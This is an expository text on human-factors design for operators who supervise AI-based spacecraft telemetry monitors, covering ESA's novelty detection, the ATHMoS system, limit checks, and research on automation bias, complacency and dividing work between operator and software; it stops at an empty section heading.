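# Human-factors design for operators supervising AI-assisted telemetry monitors

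## Telemetry, AI monitors and the operator's job

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a remote or complex system automatically sends to the people who monitor it. A satellite sends temperatures, battery levels, tank pressures and the on-or-off state of its instruments. Electrodes on a hospital patient's chest send a heart rhythm, and a refinery sends flows and pressures. The older way to monitor telemetry is the limit check, which raises an alarm when a value leaves a fixed range. An AI monitor is software that learns what is usual from past telemetry and flags departures from it. Both methods only raise alerts. An operator has to notice each alert, work out whether it matters and act, and may also have to catch faults that produced no alert. Human factors is the study of how people do this kind of work with machines, and human-factors design means fitting the equipment and the job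 to what people can do.

AI monitors are useful for spacecraft because operators have too many telemetry parameters to read a plot of each one every day. A parameter is a single measured quantity, such as the temperature of one battery. Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* that each of the two GRACE Follow-On satellites has about 80,000 parameters.

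### A shift at the console

Two kinds of operators receive a spacecraft's alerts, and they do different jobs. The European Space Agency (ESA) compares its spacecraft controllers to drivers. They control the spacecraft using procedures that engineers wrote, and one of them is on duty whenever the spacecraft is in use. Spacecraft operations engineers are specialists who know each part of the spacecraft in detail. The two groups do not always receive the same alerts.

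A satellite in low orbit can exchange data with the ground only while it passes over a ground station, so controllers' shifts are organized around these passes. At the German Space Operations Center, one team covers several satellites around the clock in three shifts. Cachón Vigil, Donnaruma and Marsden (2025), in *The Human Factors*, describe passes of about ten minutes, with 15 to 30 minutes of work before and after each one to prepare commands, write up the log and verify the downloaded files. Between passes, controllers have no contact with any of the satellites for 45 minutes on average and up to 90, and they use this time for other tasks.

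The pass is repetitive. For Sentinel-5P, an ESA satellite that measures atmospheric composition, *Automation of the Sentinel-5P Routine Pass Activities* (Mesples, Moore and colleagues, 2023) lists these steps: connect the links to the ground station, confirm that the signal has arrived, check the spacecraft's status, request the system log and the stored telemetry, clear the onboard store, and disconnect. A controller who sees an anomaly reports it to the operations engineer on call.

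Geostationary satellites stay over one point on the equator and never drop out of contact, so somebody has to watch them all the time. When the German team took on two of them in January 2024, it installed audible alarms and gave each satellite nine screens instead of the usual three. At night and on holidays, a single operator now looks after the whole fleet, and a colleague on call must be able to reach the control room within an hour.

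Software now does much of the commanding. The automation system for EnMAP, a German Earth-observation satellite, sends about 95 per cent of the satellite's commands. At the start of each pass, the system compares a set of telemetry values with the expected values and can suppress all commanding if they look wrong. Hoffmann, Zimmermann and Harder (2025), in *Automated Ground Segment Operations with EnMAP*, say that this shifts the operator's main task from commanding to monitoring the automation. They also describe the lack of audible notifications as a weakness of their set-up, because an operator looking after several missions does not always notice a visual alarm straight away.

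Since April 2018 a single ESA controller has run three space observatories at once: XMM-Newton, INTEGRAL and Gaia. *Multi-Mission Spacecraft Operations by a single operator* (Edirimanne, Coe and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agency avoids overwhelming that controller with alarms. During a two-hour window for sending commands to Gaia, the ordinary alarms from the other two spacecraft are off, and only a short list of safety-critical "Super Alarms" can interrupt. If something goes wrong, the controller follows a dedicated procedure that sets which mission has priority and points to the instructions for it, so that the controller deals with one emergency at a time. For a faulty instrument on XMM-Newton, the controller's job usually ends once the instrument is in a safe state, and automation or an on-call engineer then brings it back into use. This division of work let ESA cut controller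 training from ten months to six, but it also led to some lost observing time in the early months.

Operators respond to an alarm in a fixed order. ESA's *Routine operations* lists the steps as stabilising the spacecraft, isolating the cause, and then either fixing the fault or devising a way around it. Guidance from The Aerospace Corporation (2013), an American research organisation, likewise allows the crew no interpretation until the spacecraft is in a safe configuration. This approach suits foreseen faults that have a written procedure, but an AI monitor is most useful for unforeseen behaviour, which has no procedure, so the operator has to start an investigation when the alert arrives.

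At the end of a shift, ESA's controllers print handover sheets from the tool that displays upcoming events for all three missions. The German team redesigned its handover form to make it easier to read, and its running log of past anomalies has become a reference that operators search when a problem looks familiar. Patterson and Woods (2001), in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, observed sixteen handovers during one shuttle flight and found that a missing update could leave a controller unprepared for what came next. They had in mind on-call staffing, which is more or less how the German centre covers its night shift, and where the person who arrives to help has to catch up while the problem is still growing.

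### Limit checks and what they miss

Most of the alarms in these control rooms come from limit checks. In the simplest kind, an engineer sets an upper and a lower bound for a parameter. *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014) describes the usual refinement, which uses two nested pairs of bounds. Crossing the inner, soft limit triggers a warning to pay attention, while crossing the outer, hard limit triggers an error that requires attention. Engineers can also set different limits for different situations, such as each working mode of an instrument.

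The check is simple, and anyone can see why it fired, but it misses changes that stay within the limits. Suppose a temperature has always cycled between 20 and 30 degrees, with limits at 10 and 40. If it settles at 36, its average has changed a great deal and its cycle has vanished, but no alarm sounds. Similarly, in 2010, friction rose in one of the reaction wheels, the flywheels that turn a spacecraft, on ESA's Venus Express orbiter. The reading climbed towards the upper limit without crossing it, and the engineers noticed only because they were already watching the wheels closely.

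Engineers set limits for only some of the parameters, and they must update those limits as the spacecraft ages or enters a new phase of its mission. Many alarms are also expected. ESA's *Novelty Detection*, a web page on the agency's early AI monitor, gives the example of a receiver setting that goes out of limits whenever a ground station picks up or loses the satellite's signal, so every pass triggers two alarms even when nothing is wrong.

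A thermostat on XMM-Newton best shows the gap. It had worked the same way for ten years, but in mid-May 2009 the temperature at which it opened began to fall, and by mid-July its two switching points nearly met. The thermostat then failed to close in time, and the temperature dropped to almost 22 degrees. Nobody noticed, because this was still within limits. On 13 July the temperature fell to 21.25 degrees, which crossed the limit and set off the alarm. For much of those two months the readings had varied less than they would with a healthy thermostat, so they were what Martínez Heras and Donati call "more in limits" than before.

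### ESA's novelty detection

Their answer was to compare each parameter with its own past. The software cuts the telemetry into periods of equal length, 48 hours in XMM-Newton's case because that is one orbit, and reduces each period to four numbers: the average, the standard deviation, the maximum and the minimum. The distance between two periods X and Y is then

d(X, Y) = √[(avg_X − avg_Y)² + (std_X − std_Y)² + (max_X − max_Y)² + (min_X − min_Y)²]

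Some parameters vary far more than others in normal operation, so a fixed cut-off on this distance would work poorly. The method instead compares how far a new period lies from its nearest neighbours with how tightly those neighbours cluster, and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the behaviour is new. It does this with 10, 20 and 30 neighbours and keeps the lowest probability, which limits false alarms. Because it analyses each parameter separately, it will miss a fault that shows only in the relation between two parameters.

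The developers call their method novelty detection because it estimates the probability that a parameter is behaving in a new way, not that something has failed. They had set out to detect anomalies but, in the web page's words, "did not reach that far yet". Flight control engineers decide whether the new behavior is a fault or a harmless new routine.

The prototype used data from January to March 2009 as examples of normal behaviour and flagged the XMM-Newton thermostat two months before the limit alarm. However, this was a test on old data, and the developers chose a fault that the flight control team had already documented. In live use, the thermostat would have been one entry in a daily list, and an engineer would still have had to decide to investigate it.

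The XMM-Newton team assessed the prototype on a reaction wheel with growing friction. With May 2005 as the healthy reference, the prototype flagged the wheel in data from May 2010 with probabilities the team considered high enough to take seriously. The team concluded that an earlier warning, followed by earlier relubrication, could have saved the wheel's lifetime. That may be true, but comparing two months five years apart doesn't show how much earlier the warning would have come. The team adopted the tool, which by 2014 was checking about 2,000 XMM-Newton parameters every day and ranking whatever looked new. Its users praised the small number of false alarms, but Martínez Heras and Donati give no rate.

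### ATHMoS, step by step

The German Space Operations Center built a related AI monitor, the Automated Telemetry Health Monitoring System (ATHMoS). It went into service in 2022 for the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, where it analyses more than 1,000 parameters.

The software begins with a year of past telemetry for each parameter, enough to cover seasonal changes. It discards stretches with gaps, puts the rest on an even time grid and classifies the parameter as continuous, like a temperature, or discrete, like an on-off flag. For continuous parameters it also makes a smoothed copy, so it can treat the underlying signal and the noise separately.

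Next it cuts the year into 1.5-hour windows, each roughly as long as one low orbit, and starts a new window every 30 minutes. That makes 48 windows a day and about 17,500 in the year. Each window becomes a feature vector, a short list of statistics used in place of the raw data.

This year of data is unlabelled and may well contain faults, so a clustering step removes the outliers. *Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations* (Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer, 2023) defines these as patterns that appear in less than one per cent of the windows. The step cannot distinguish rare faults from rare but harmless events, which probably helps to explain why manoeuvres and maintenance later appeared among the false alarms.

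The remaining data form the model of normal behaviour. The software compares each new window with its nearest neighbours in that model and gives it a novelty score from 0 to 100 per cent. The score measures how much the window differs from the past, so a score of 95 per cent does not mean a 95 per cent chance that something has broken.

High priority requires three consecutive windows to score above 90 per cent. For example, the windows that start at 9:30, 10:00 and 10:30 all contain an event at 10:40, so all three must exceed that score. Helmsauer and colleagues describe the rule as a way to single out sustained deviations, and in practice it mostly does, but a short disturbance can also qualify if it is large enough to distort every window that contains it.

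ATHMoS keeps a second model for each parameter, trained on the most recent month. It updates this model daily and the one-year model weekly. If a window looks very unusual against the year but ordinary against the past month, the software labels it a trend and does not give it high priority. Batteries and sensors age, and Schlag and colleagues regard most slow drifts as normal. The drift in the XMM-Newton thermostat was not, so somebody still needs to look at windows labelled as trends.

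All of this runs once a day on archived data, so nobody learns of the oddity at 10:40 until the next run. Subsystem engineers then see it as a red band on a plot in the centre's web-based viewing tool. A limit check can alert the controller at the console while the satellite is still overhead. ATHMoS is good for finding the start of a slow decline among a thousand parameters, but it is no use for an emergency during a pass, so the limit checks have to stay.

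Three years of service exposed several problems with the design. On-off flags often have nothing to do with the orbit, so a 1.5-hour window gave too little context, and the flags produced more false alarms than temperatures or voltages. By 2025 the developers planned to give them 24-hour windows. The original smoothing method distorted the edges of regular, noise-free signals and spread real novelties over too long a period, so the team replaced it. Counters, which only increase or reset, needed their own category.

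Helmsauer and colleagues report that ATHMoS detected all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed. This is encouraging but hard to weigh, because the report comes from the developers and, without a complete set of labelled faults to test against, "all" can only mean all the anomalies somebody knew about. The centre was satisfied enough to offer the system to any of its missions. By December 2025, when Helmsauer, Del Moro and Schlag presented its status in *ATHMoS* (2025) at a symposium in Darmstadt, the system was also in use for the GRACE Follow-On satellites. The developers were preparing a real-time version to run on board a small satellite, CAPTn-1.

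### Terms for what the monitor and the operator do

A novelty is behaviour that differs statistically from the training data, whether or not anything is wrong. An anomaly is behaviour that indicates a fault or a developing problem. AI monitors of this kind detect novelties, but people want to know about anomalies, so much of the operator's work is deciding which novelties are anomalies.

A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no anomaly, such as the receiver alarm on every pass. A miss is an anomaly that produces no alert, such as the thermostat problem that the limit check didn't flag for two months.

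Compliance means acting on an alert, as when the engineer sees the red band and opens the plot. Reliance means taking the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, as when the engineer sees no red band and leaves the plot closed. Neither is a mistake in itself, and an engineer with a thousand parameters has to rely on the monitor for most of them. Problems start when the engineer trusts the monitor more than its record justifies.

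Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. For example, an engineer might see a temperature curve change shape but dismiss it because the software labelled it normal. Complacency means checking too little, as when the engineer never looks at the curve and so never sees the contrary evidence. Both can lead to the same missed fault, but improving the plot helps only engineers who look at it.

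Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A controller can know that a voltage has dropped without knowing that the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, or that the voltage should recover within half an hour. *Investigating UX UI design for Columbus Operations* (2025) lists situation awareness, workload, human error and multitasking as factors to take into account in the software used by the flight controllers of Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station. Nobody had formally analysed the current version of the software on those points before.

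### Other control rooms

How much this matters depends on how long the operator has to respond and how much harm a miss can do. Spacecraft operators often have time. Mesples and colleagues note that most missions today can protect themselves well enough that the ground need not respond in real time, though XMM-Newton and INTEGRAL, both older designs, still have a long list of faults that need an urgent first response. A miss can end the whole mission, because sending someone to repair a spacecraft is almost never possible. Hospital cardiac telemetry allows much less time. A technician may be watching dozens of patients, and some heart rhythms kill within minutes, so a monitor that reported once a day would be useless. In a refinery or chemical plant, the operator more often has minutes or hours, and separate shutdown systems provide backup, but a miss can lead to anything from a spoiled batch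 to an explosion. On a power grid, protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, faster than any person could. Operators then have minutes to respond while the remaining lines carry the extra load, and if they miss an overload, the outage can spread across a region.

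## How over-reliance on automated alerts arises

Over-reliance means trusting a monitor more than its record justifies. Researchers have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly with aircraft and industrial plants in mind. They agree that people with an automated aid sometimes miss things they would have caught without it, but they agree much less about why, and some think "over-reliance" is often the wrong name for the problem.

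### The work that automation leaves over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a process plant, the operator's job is then to check that the automatic system works and take over when it doesn't. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over from an automatic controller is a skill that fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of watching a controller do the job, an experienced operator may overshoot too. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which makes the job harder than normal.

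Diagnostic skill also fades without practice. People recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never acquire. The same could easily happen with telemetry, because an engineer who has only opened the plots that the software flagged has seen few ordinary ones to compare them with.

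Operators also need time to build a mental picture of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but on-call engineers don't have that time to prepare.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible for people, although it looks like the easier job. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore have to rely on automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms stop working. An operator who has seen them work for months will not be checking for failures. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can copy out readings without taking them in.

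Bainbridge also argued that if a plant uses a computer because it judges better than a person, the person has no good standard for rejecting its judgement. This applies even more strongly to AI monitors than to the controllers of 1983. Nobody can repeat ATHMoS's daily comparisons by hand, so the engineer can only ask whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's data and reports no new experiment. The half-hour limit on sustained attention applies to a controller who watches a geostationary satellite through a quiet night, but it has little bearing on an engineer who opens a list of novelties each morning. Loss of practice is a problem for both.

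### Steady performance and missed failures

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. They ran two experiments with 40 people on a PC flight simulation. A technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 adult participants.

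Each person did three tasks on one screen: keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick, keeping two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps, and supervising software that monitored four gauges. When the software detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

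In one experiment, 16 malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For some people, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The two groups performed about equally at first, but from the second block onwards the people with constant software caught significantly fewer of the malfunctions it missed. The people with changing software were catching more than 80 per cent of them after the fourth block. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved, but never caught up with the other group.

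People did not do significantly better when the constant software caught 14 malfunctions than when it caught only 9. Those whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes had plenty of chances to learn how poor it was, but they did about as badly as those whose software missed two. Parasuraman's group explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an early view of a device and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. If that is right, a monitor can encourage complacency by being consistent, even when it isn't very good.

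The 1993 paper also found that people detected failures very efficiently when they had only the gauges to supervise, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability was constant. The neglect seems to come from having other tasks. An ESA controller who runs three observatories at once normally has them, as does an engineer with a thousand parameters to watch and meetings to attend.

These results have limits. The experimenters told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, so some of the neglect came from following instructions, although they also told them to watch for malfunctions the automation missed. The monitor in the experiment failed two to seven times in ten minutes, far more often than one that misses a fault every few months. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still do harm with software that was at least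 99 per cent reliable, but they did not test this.

### Errors of omission and commission

The gauge experiment measured how people respond when a monitor gives no alert. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues also studied wrong advice. They distinguish omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it, from commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it.

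*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises an early experiment by Mosier, from 1992, in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. Some used an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a larger experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target throughout and also had to respond to 100 events on a set of gauges and a map. Half of the students had an aid that prompted them about events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. On six events the aid gave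 no prompt, and on six others its recommendation was wrong.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation was wrong, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

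Yet the aid helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally, but on a spacecraft one missed anomaly can outweigh years of time saved on routine checks.

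The students underestimated the aid. It prompted them on 94 per cent of events, but their average guess was 81 per cent. They still relied on it, so these errors are hard to explain by excessive trust alone.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person or better training would help. Two-person crews made commission and omission errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, however, concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that experts show it as well as novices. Still, the training result in the crew study makes sense, because a trained person has something to check, and a moment to check it, only when an alert appears.

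### Looking, judging and giving up the search

Jovchevski and colleagues use the term weak automation bias for cases where an operator never looks at evidence that contradicts the software, which they consider close to complacency. In strong automation bias, the operator sees that evidence and follows the software anyway. They cite the American Patriot missile system, which engaged two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War and killed three aircrew. Its operators had seen that some displays were wrong but still acted on its threat classification.

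Operators may over-rely on alerts because they believe the computer's judgment is superior or because they put too little attention and effort into checking it. Which cause is more common probably depends on how hard the evidence is to reach. In the research that Jovchevski and colleagues review, when people had all the data in front of them, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether they followed bad advice. When they had to find the data, attention and effort mattered more. A telemetry engineer who has to leave the alert list and load a plot in another program is in the second situation.

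Over-reliance can also arise through mechanisms that have little to do with trust. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) studied breast-cancer screening software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms but leaves experts to decide whether to recall the patient for more tests. The software reduced errors by some experts on some cases and increased errors by others, and the harm could occur among experts who said they distrusted it.

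Researchers suggest several ways this could happen. False marks take time to dismiss, so a hurried reader may not finish searching the rest of the image. Tuning the software to catch more cancers usually produces more false marks, which can make this worse. A reader may also treat the absence of a mark as evidence against cancer, although the designers did not intend this. Readers may also become less cautious about borderline features. Someone who would have recalled a patient on moderate suspicion may now wait to see whether the software marks the feature.

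That last mechanism is easy to imagine with telemetry. Before the AI monitor was introduced, an engineer who saw the XMM-Newton thermostat begin to drift might have asked a colleague about it. Afterwards, the same engineer might wait for the monitor to flag it. A reminder to look at the data more often would not help, because the engineer has already looked and may even have noticed the drift.

### False alarms, misses and where attention goes

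Experience with a monitor's errors changes how people use it. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when there is no alert. Undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. Meyer's account also implies that false alerts should reduce compliance and missed faults should reduce reliance. If many alerts are false, people answer them slowly or ignore them. If the monitor misses many faults, people still believe its alerts but don't trust its silence, so they keep checking the raw data and neglect their other work.

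Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how separate the effects are. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and students had to work out its value and compare it with a target value and a permitted range, both of which changed every 30 seconds. Each student did 80 trials, half of which included a failure. Students had either no aid or one of three aids that sounded an alert. The experimenters told them in advance whether their aid made errors and, if so, what kind.

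The main measure of detection was sensitivity, or d′, from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real failures that a person reported, F is the share of normal trials on which the person reported a failure, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone with 95 per cent hits and 5 per cent false reports scores about 3.3, and someone who guesses scores 0.

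| Aid | Aid's errors in 80 trials | Sensitivity (d′) | Average response time | Response time after a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | None | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Miss-prone | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Misses had the effect Meyer's account implies. Students with the miss-prone aid answered its few alerts as quickly as students with a perfect aid. When it was silent, they watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed. But watching the gauge made them somewhat less accurate with the joystick, and they reported failures on 18 per cent of the trials where nothing was wrong.

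False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with a perfect aid, and they rejected 7 per cent of true alerts. But false alarms also reduced reliance. The aid never missed a failure, and the students knew which kind of error it made, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded, but they kept looking at it. Before any alert or failure, their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with no aid or a perfect one. The extra watching did not help them detect failures; they had the lowest sensitivity of any group.

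Dixon and colleagues offer a few possible reasons. Frequent sounds may pull attention to the gauge. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may convince people that the aid is bad in general. Or people may glance at the gauge ahead of time to judge the next alert faster, although they judged it more slowly.

The experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Each group had only about eight students, both faulty aids were wrong on 40 per cent of trials, and a fault occurred every minute on average. The students also adjusted to a bad aid rather than over-relying on it, but people have much less reason to adjust when a monitor is right nearly all the time.

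In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) examined the idea that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more. Sixty-eight people supervised simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms, and the experimenters made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust then fell by a similar amount with either aid, but people still complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. Noticeability may therefore explain why false alarms generally harm trust more, but not why the two kinds of error change behaviour in different directions.

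The result still doesn't show that compliance and reliance are independent. The students in Dixon's study also relied more on the false-alarm-prone aid than on the miss-prone one, and false alarms still took up attention that a perfect aid would have left free. A designer who raises a monitor's sensitivity to avoid misses should expect slower responses to true alerts, and probably less attention to other tasks.

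### More automation, worse failures

The software's share of the work also matters. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found that people with more automation performed better while it worked but worse when it failed, and had poorer situation awareness. The harm was most likely once the software moved from helping people analyse information to choosing actions for them.

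An AI monitor that only flags unusual telemetry stays on the safer side of that line, while EnMAP's automation, which can suppress all commanding at the start of a pass, is past it. A monitor can also cross the line gradually, for instance when its developers add a probable cause to each alert and later a recommended procedure. Each addition usually saves operators time, but it gives them less practice for when the recommendation is wrong.

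### When leaving the monitor alone is sensible

Some researchers object to the idea of complacency. Neville Moray argued that it blames operators for problems that often lie in the design of the tool. Wickens and Dixon argued that operators who depend on an imperfect aid may know it is imperfect and choose to save their attention for other work. On this view, checking the aid infrequently is often a reasonable decision that looks bad only after a failure.

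Skitka's results partly support the objection. A student who followed the aid without checking anything else would have got 88 out of 100 events right, better than the average for students who did all the work themselves. Checking every recommendation would have been better still, but it would have taken attention from the joystick.

A rough calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let c be the cost of looking at one quiet parameter, p the chance that the look reveals an anomaly the monitor missed, and L the loss that finding it would prevent. The look pays for itself when

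p × L > c

Suppose an engineer takes one minute to check a telemetry parameter, and one check in 100,000 reveals an anomaly that the monitor missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if catching the anomaly saves more than 100,000 minutes of work, or about 1,700 hours. Catching one in the main battery of a satellite that nobody can repair would easily save that much, but catching one in a spare temperature sensor, when there are several, probably would not. Checking all 1,000 parameters once a day would take almost 17 hours, so a sensible engineer has to leave most of them to the monitor.

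Nobody knows the monitor's true miss rate, because a team learns of a miss only when something else reveals the anomaly, such as a limit alarm, a later failure or an engineer who happened to look. If everyone stops checking parameters the monitor has not flagged, the count of known misses stays near zero and the monitor seems trustworthy. Relying on it can be reasonable given the available record, even though that record is very poor evidence of how often it misses anomalies.

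Distinguishing over-reliance from sensible delegation requires looking at more than the error. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the software was within the operator's reach. They also exclude cases where an unreasonable workload left no time to use that evidence. An engineer who misses a fault that no plot could have shown has not over-relied on the software. On this account, a controller handling three emergencies alone has not either, even though the outcome may be just as bad.

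Someone who delegates sensibly will check more closely when a monitor has a poor record, or when a parameter's failure would end the mission. But Parasuraman's participants checked software that caught 9 of 16 faults no better than software that caught 14. This is the strongest evidence here that complacency is more than a sensible saving of effort, though it comes from only one experiment, in which a missed fault had no consequences for the participants.

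### Newer experiments with AI

Most of this evidence comes from students or other volunteers doing simple tasks with scripted automation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 quantitative experiments on AI advice, published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. It confirms some of the older findings, including the roles of trust and limited attention. It also finds that automation bias varies with professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how hard the advice is to verify.

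Professional experience doesn't prevent over-reliance. In a 2023 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow the suggestions. Among pilots, however, Mosier's group found that the more experienced were more prone to omission errors. Experience may help people recognise bad advice more than it helps them notice a problem when no advice appears.

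A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Romeo and Conti discuss, found automation bias even in single-task work, such as reading electrocardiograms and looking for cancer in scans. Parasuraman and colleagues had found no complacency when people had only one task, but in their 1993 experiment a glance at four gauges was enough to catch a failure. The difference seems to depend on how hard it is to verify the software's output. Judging whether a subtle change in telemetry is new and harmful is closer to reading a scan, so giving an engineer nothing else to do would not guarantee a careful check.

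Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate, and that both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust. People can also trust an algorithm too little. After seeing it make a mistake, some reject its advice even when it outperforms them.

Researchers also still use simple simulations. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* reports an experiment that added eye tracking to an updated version of the kind of multi-task simulation Parasuraman's group used. Automation failures lowered performance and trust and increased workload, which is broadly consistent with the older studies.

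The newer work supports the older findings on wrong advice better than the older findings on errors made when the software gives no alert. In the typical AI experiment, the software gives a prediction or recommendation for every decision, so participants always have something to accept or reject. A telemetry monitor issues no alerts about most parameters on most days. The best evidence on the errors people make in that situation still comes from a few flight simulations from the 1990s, in which the software failed every few minutes.

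## Deciding what the AI monitor does and what the operator does

Designers first divide the work between the operator and the AI monitor. They start with a task analysis, in which they observe and interview operators and list the decisions operators make, the information each decision requires, and the time available for it. They then assign each step to a person or to software. Teams that skip the task analysis are likely to automate whatever is easy and leave operators with the rest, which is the problem Bainbridge described in process plants.

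### What the Columbus controllers said

Hartmann, Patsch and colleagues (2025), in *Columbus Ground Systems*, analysed one job at the German control centre for the Columbus laboratory. The controller in this job, call sign STRATOS, looks after the laboratory's computers, communications, air, power and cooling, and is the only team member who can send it commands. Four of the console's thirteen screens show the program that processes telemetry, checks limits and sends commands. Another four show a separate program that displays and plots telemetry, with about 26,000 parameters to choose from.

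The researchers first shadowed controllers and asked about their routine tasks. They drew on this and earlier research to write an interview guide on alerts, displays, errors, manual work and interruptions. Over six weeks they interviewed 13 people for one to two hours each. Twelve were among the 14 certified STRATOS controllers, and the other had recently left the job to train as a flight director. The interviewers changed the order of the questions to suit the conversation and followed up on anything new.

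The controllers liked having both visual and audible alerts, but many of those alerts were expected. When a controller opens a valve as scheduled in the day's timeline, the change can set off an out-of-limits alert because the limit checks aren't linked to the timeline. The controller then has to adjust the limits by hand. Some parameters also flickered in and out of limits. Controllers had to scroll through the list of alerts when it grew long. They also wanted different sounds for soft and hard limits.

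The console layout also caused trouble. Controllers less often used the screens farthest from their procedures and timeline, and they missed some out-of-limits conditions. Interruptions were frequent, and most controllers found it hard to return to a task afterward. Some suggested an AI assistant to keep track of unfinished tasks, while others worried that it would be complicated to build. Controllers also thought software that predicts how telemetry will change would be useful, but doubted that it would be reliable or account for what was happening at the time.

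Shadowing is worth the effort because people get used to bad tools. Hartmann and colleagues note that habit may have hidden some weaknesses from the controllers, who had no other system to compare theirs with. The interviews also can't show how often a problem occurs. The researchers sorted 862 statements, and 373 of them concerned situation awareness, but the interview guide asked about that topic at length. A design team would need alert logs to find out how many out-of-limits conditions controllers miss, and on which screens.

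### From complaints to decisions

A list of complaints is more useful when designers link each complaint to a decision. Columbus has two main pumps for its cooling water. Suppose the running pump starts to draw more current than usual. The controller then has several decisions to make, and the interviews already show where the tools make them harder.

| Decision | Information needed | What the controllers reported |
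|---|---|---|
| Is the reading current? | Age of the data, state of the radio link | The display gives no sign that a value is stale |
| Did we cause the change? | Timeline, recent commands | Expected changes trigger the same alerts as unexpected ones |
| Is the pump wearing out? | Its current over months, water flow and temperature | Good plots, but slow with large amounts of data |
| Should we switch pumps? | The procedure and its conditions, state of the other pump | Some procedures are confusing, and some links to them are missing or wrong |
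| Did the switch work? | Telemetry from after the command | It isn't always apparent that a command succeeded |

Only the question about wear requires software that learns from past telemetry. Answering the others mostly means putting existing information in one place. Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace and Google prototype AI-assisted monitoring of satellite constellations* (2026) similarly describes engineers who rotate between separate screens for the satellites, their payloads and the ground network, and who spend critical minutes matching up the data by hand when something goes wrong. A team could fix a good part of this without AI, and should probably do so first, because an AI monitor with its own window gives a controller who already has thirteen screens another place to look.

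### How much time each decision allows

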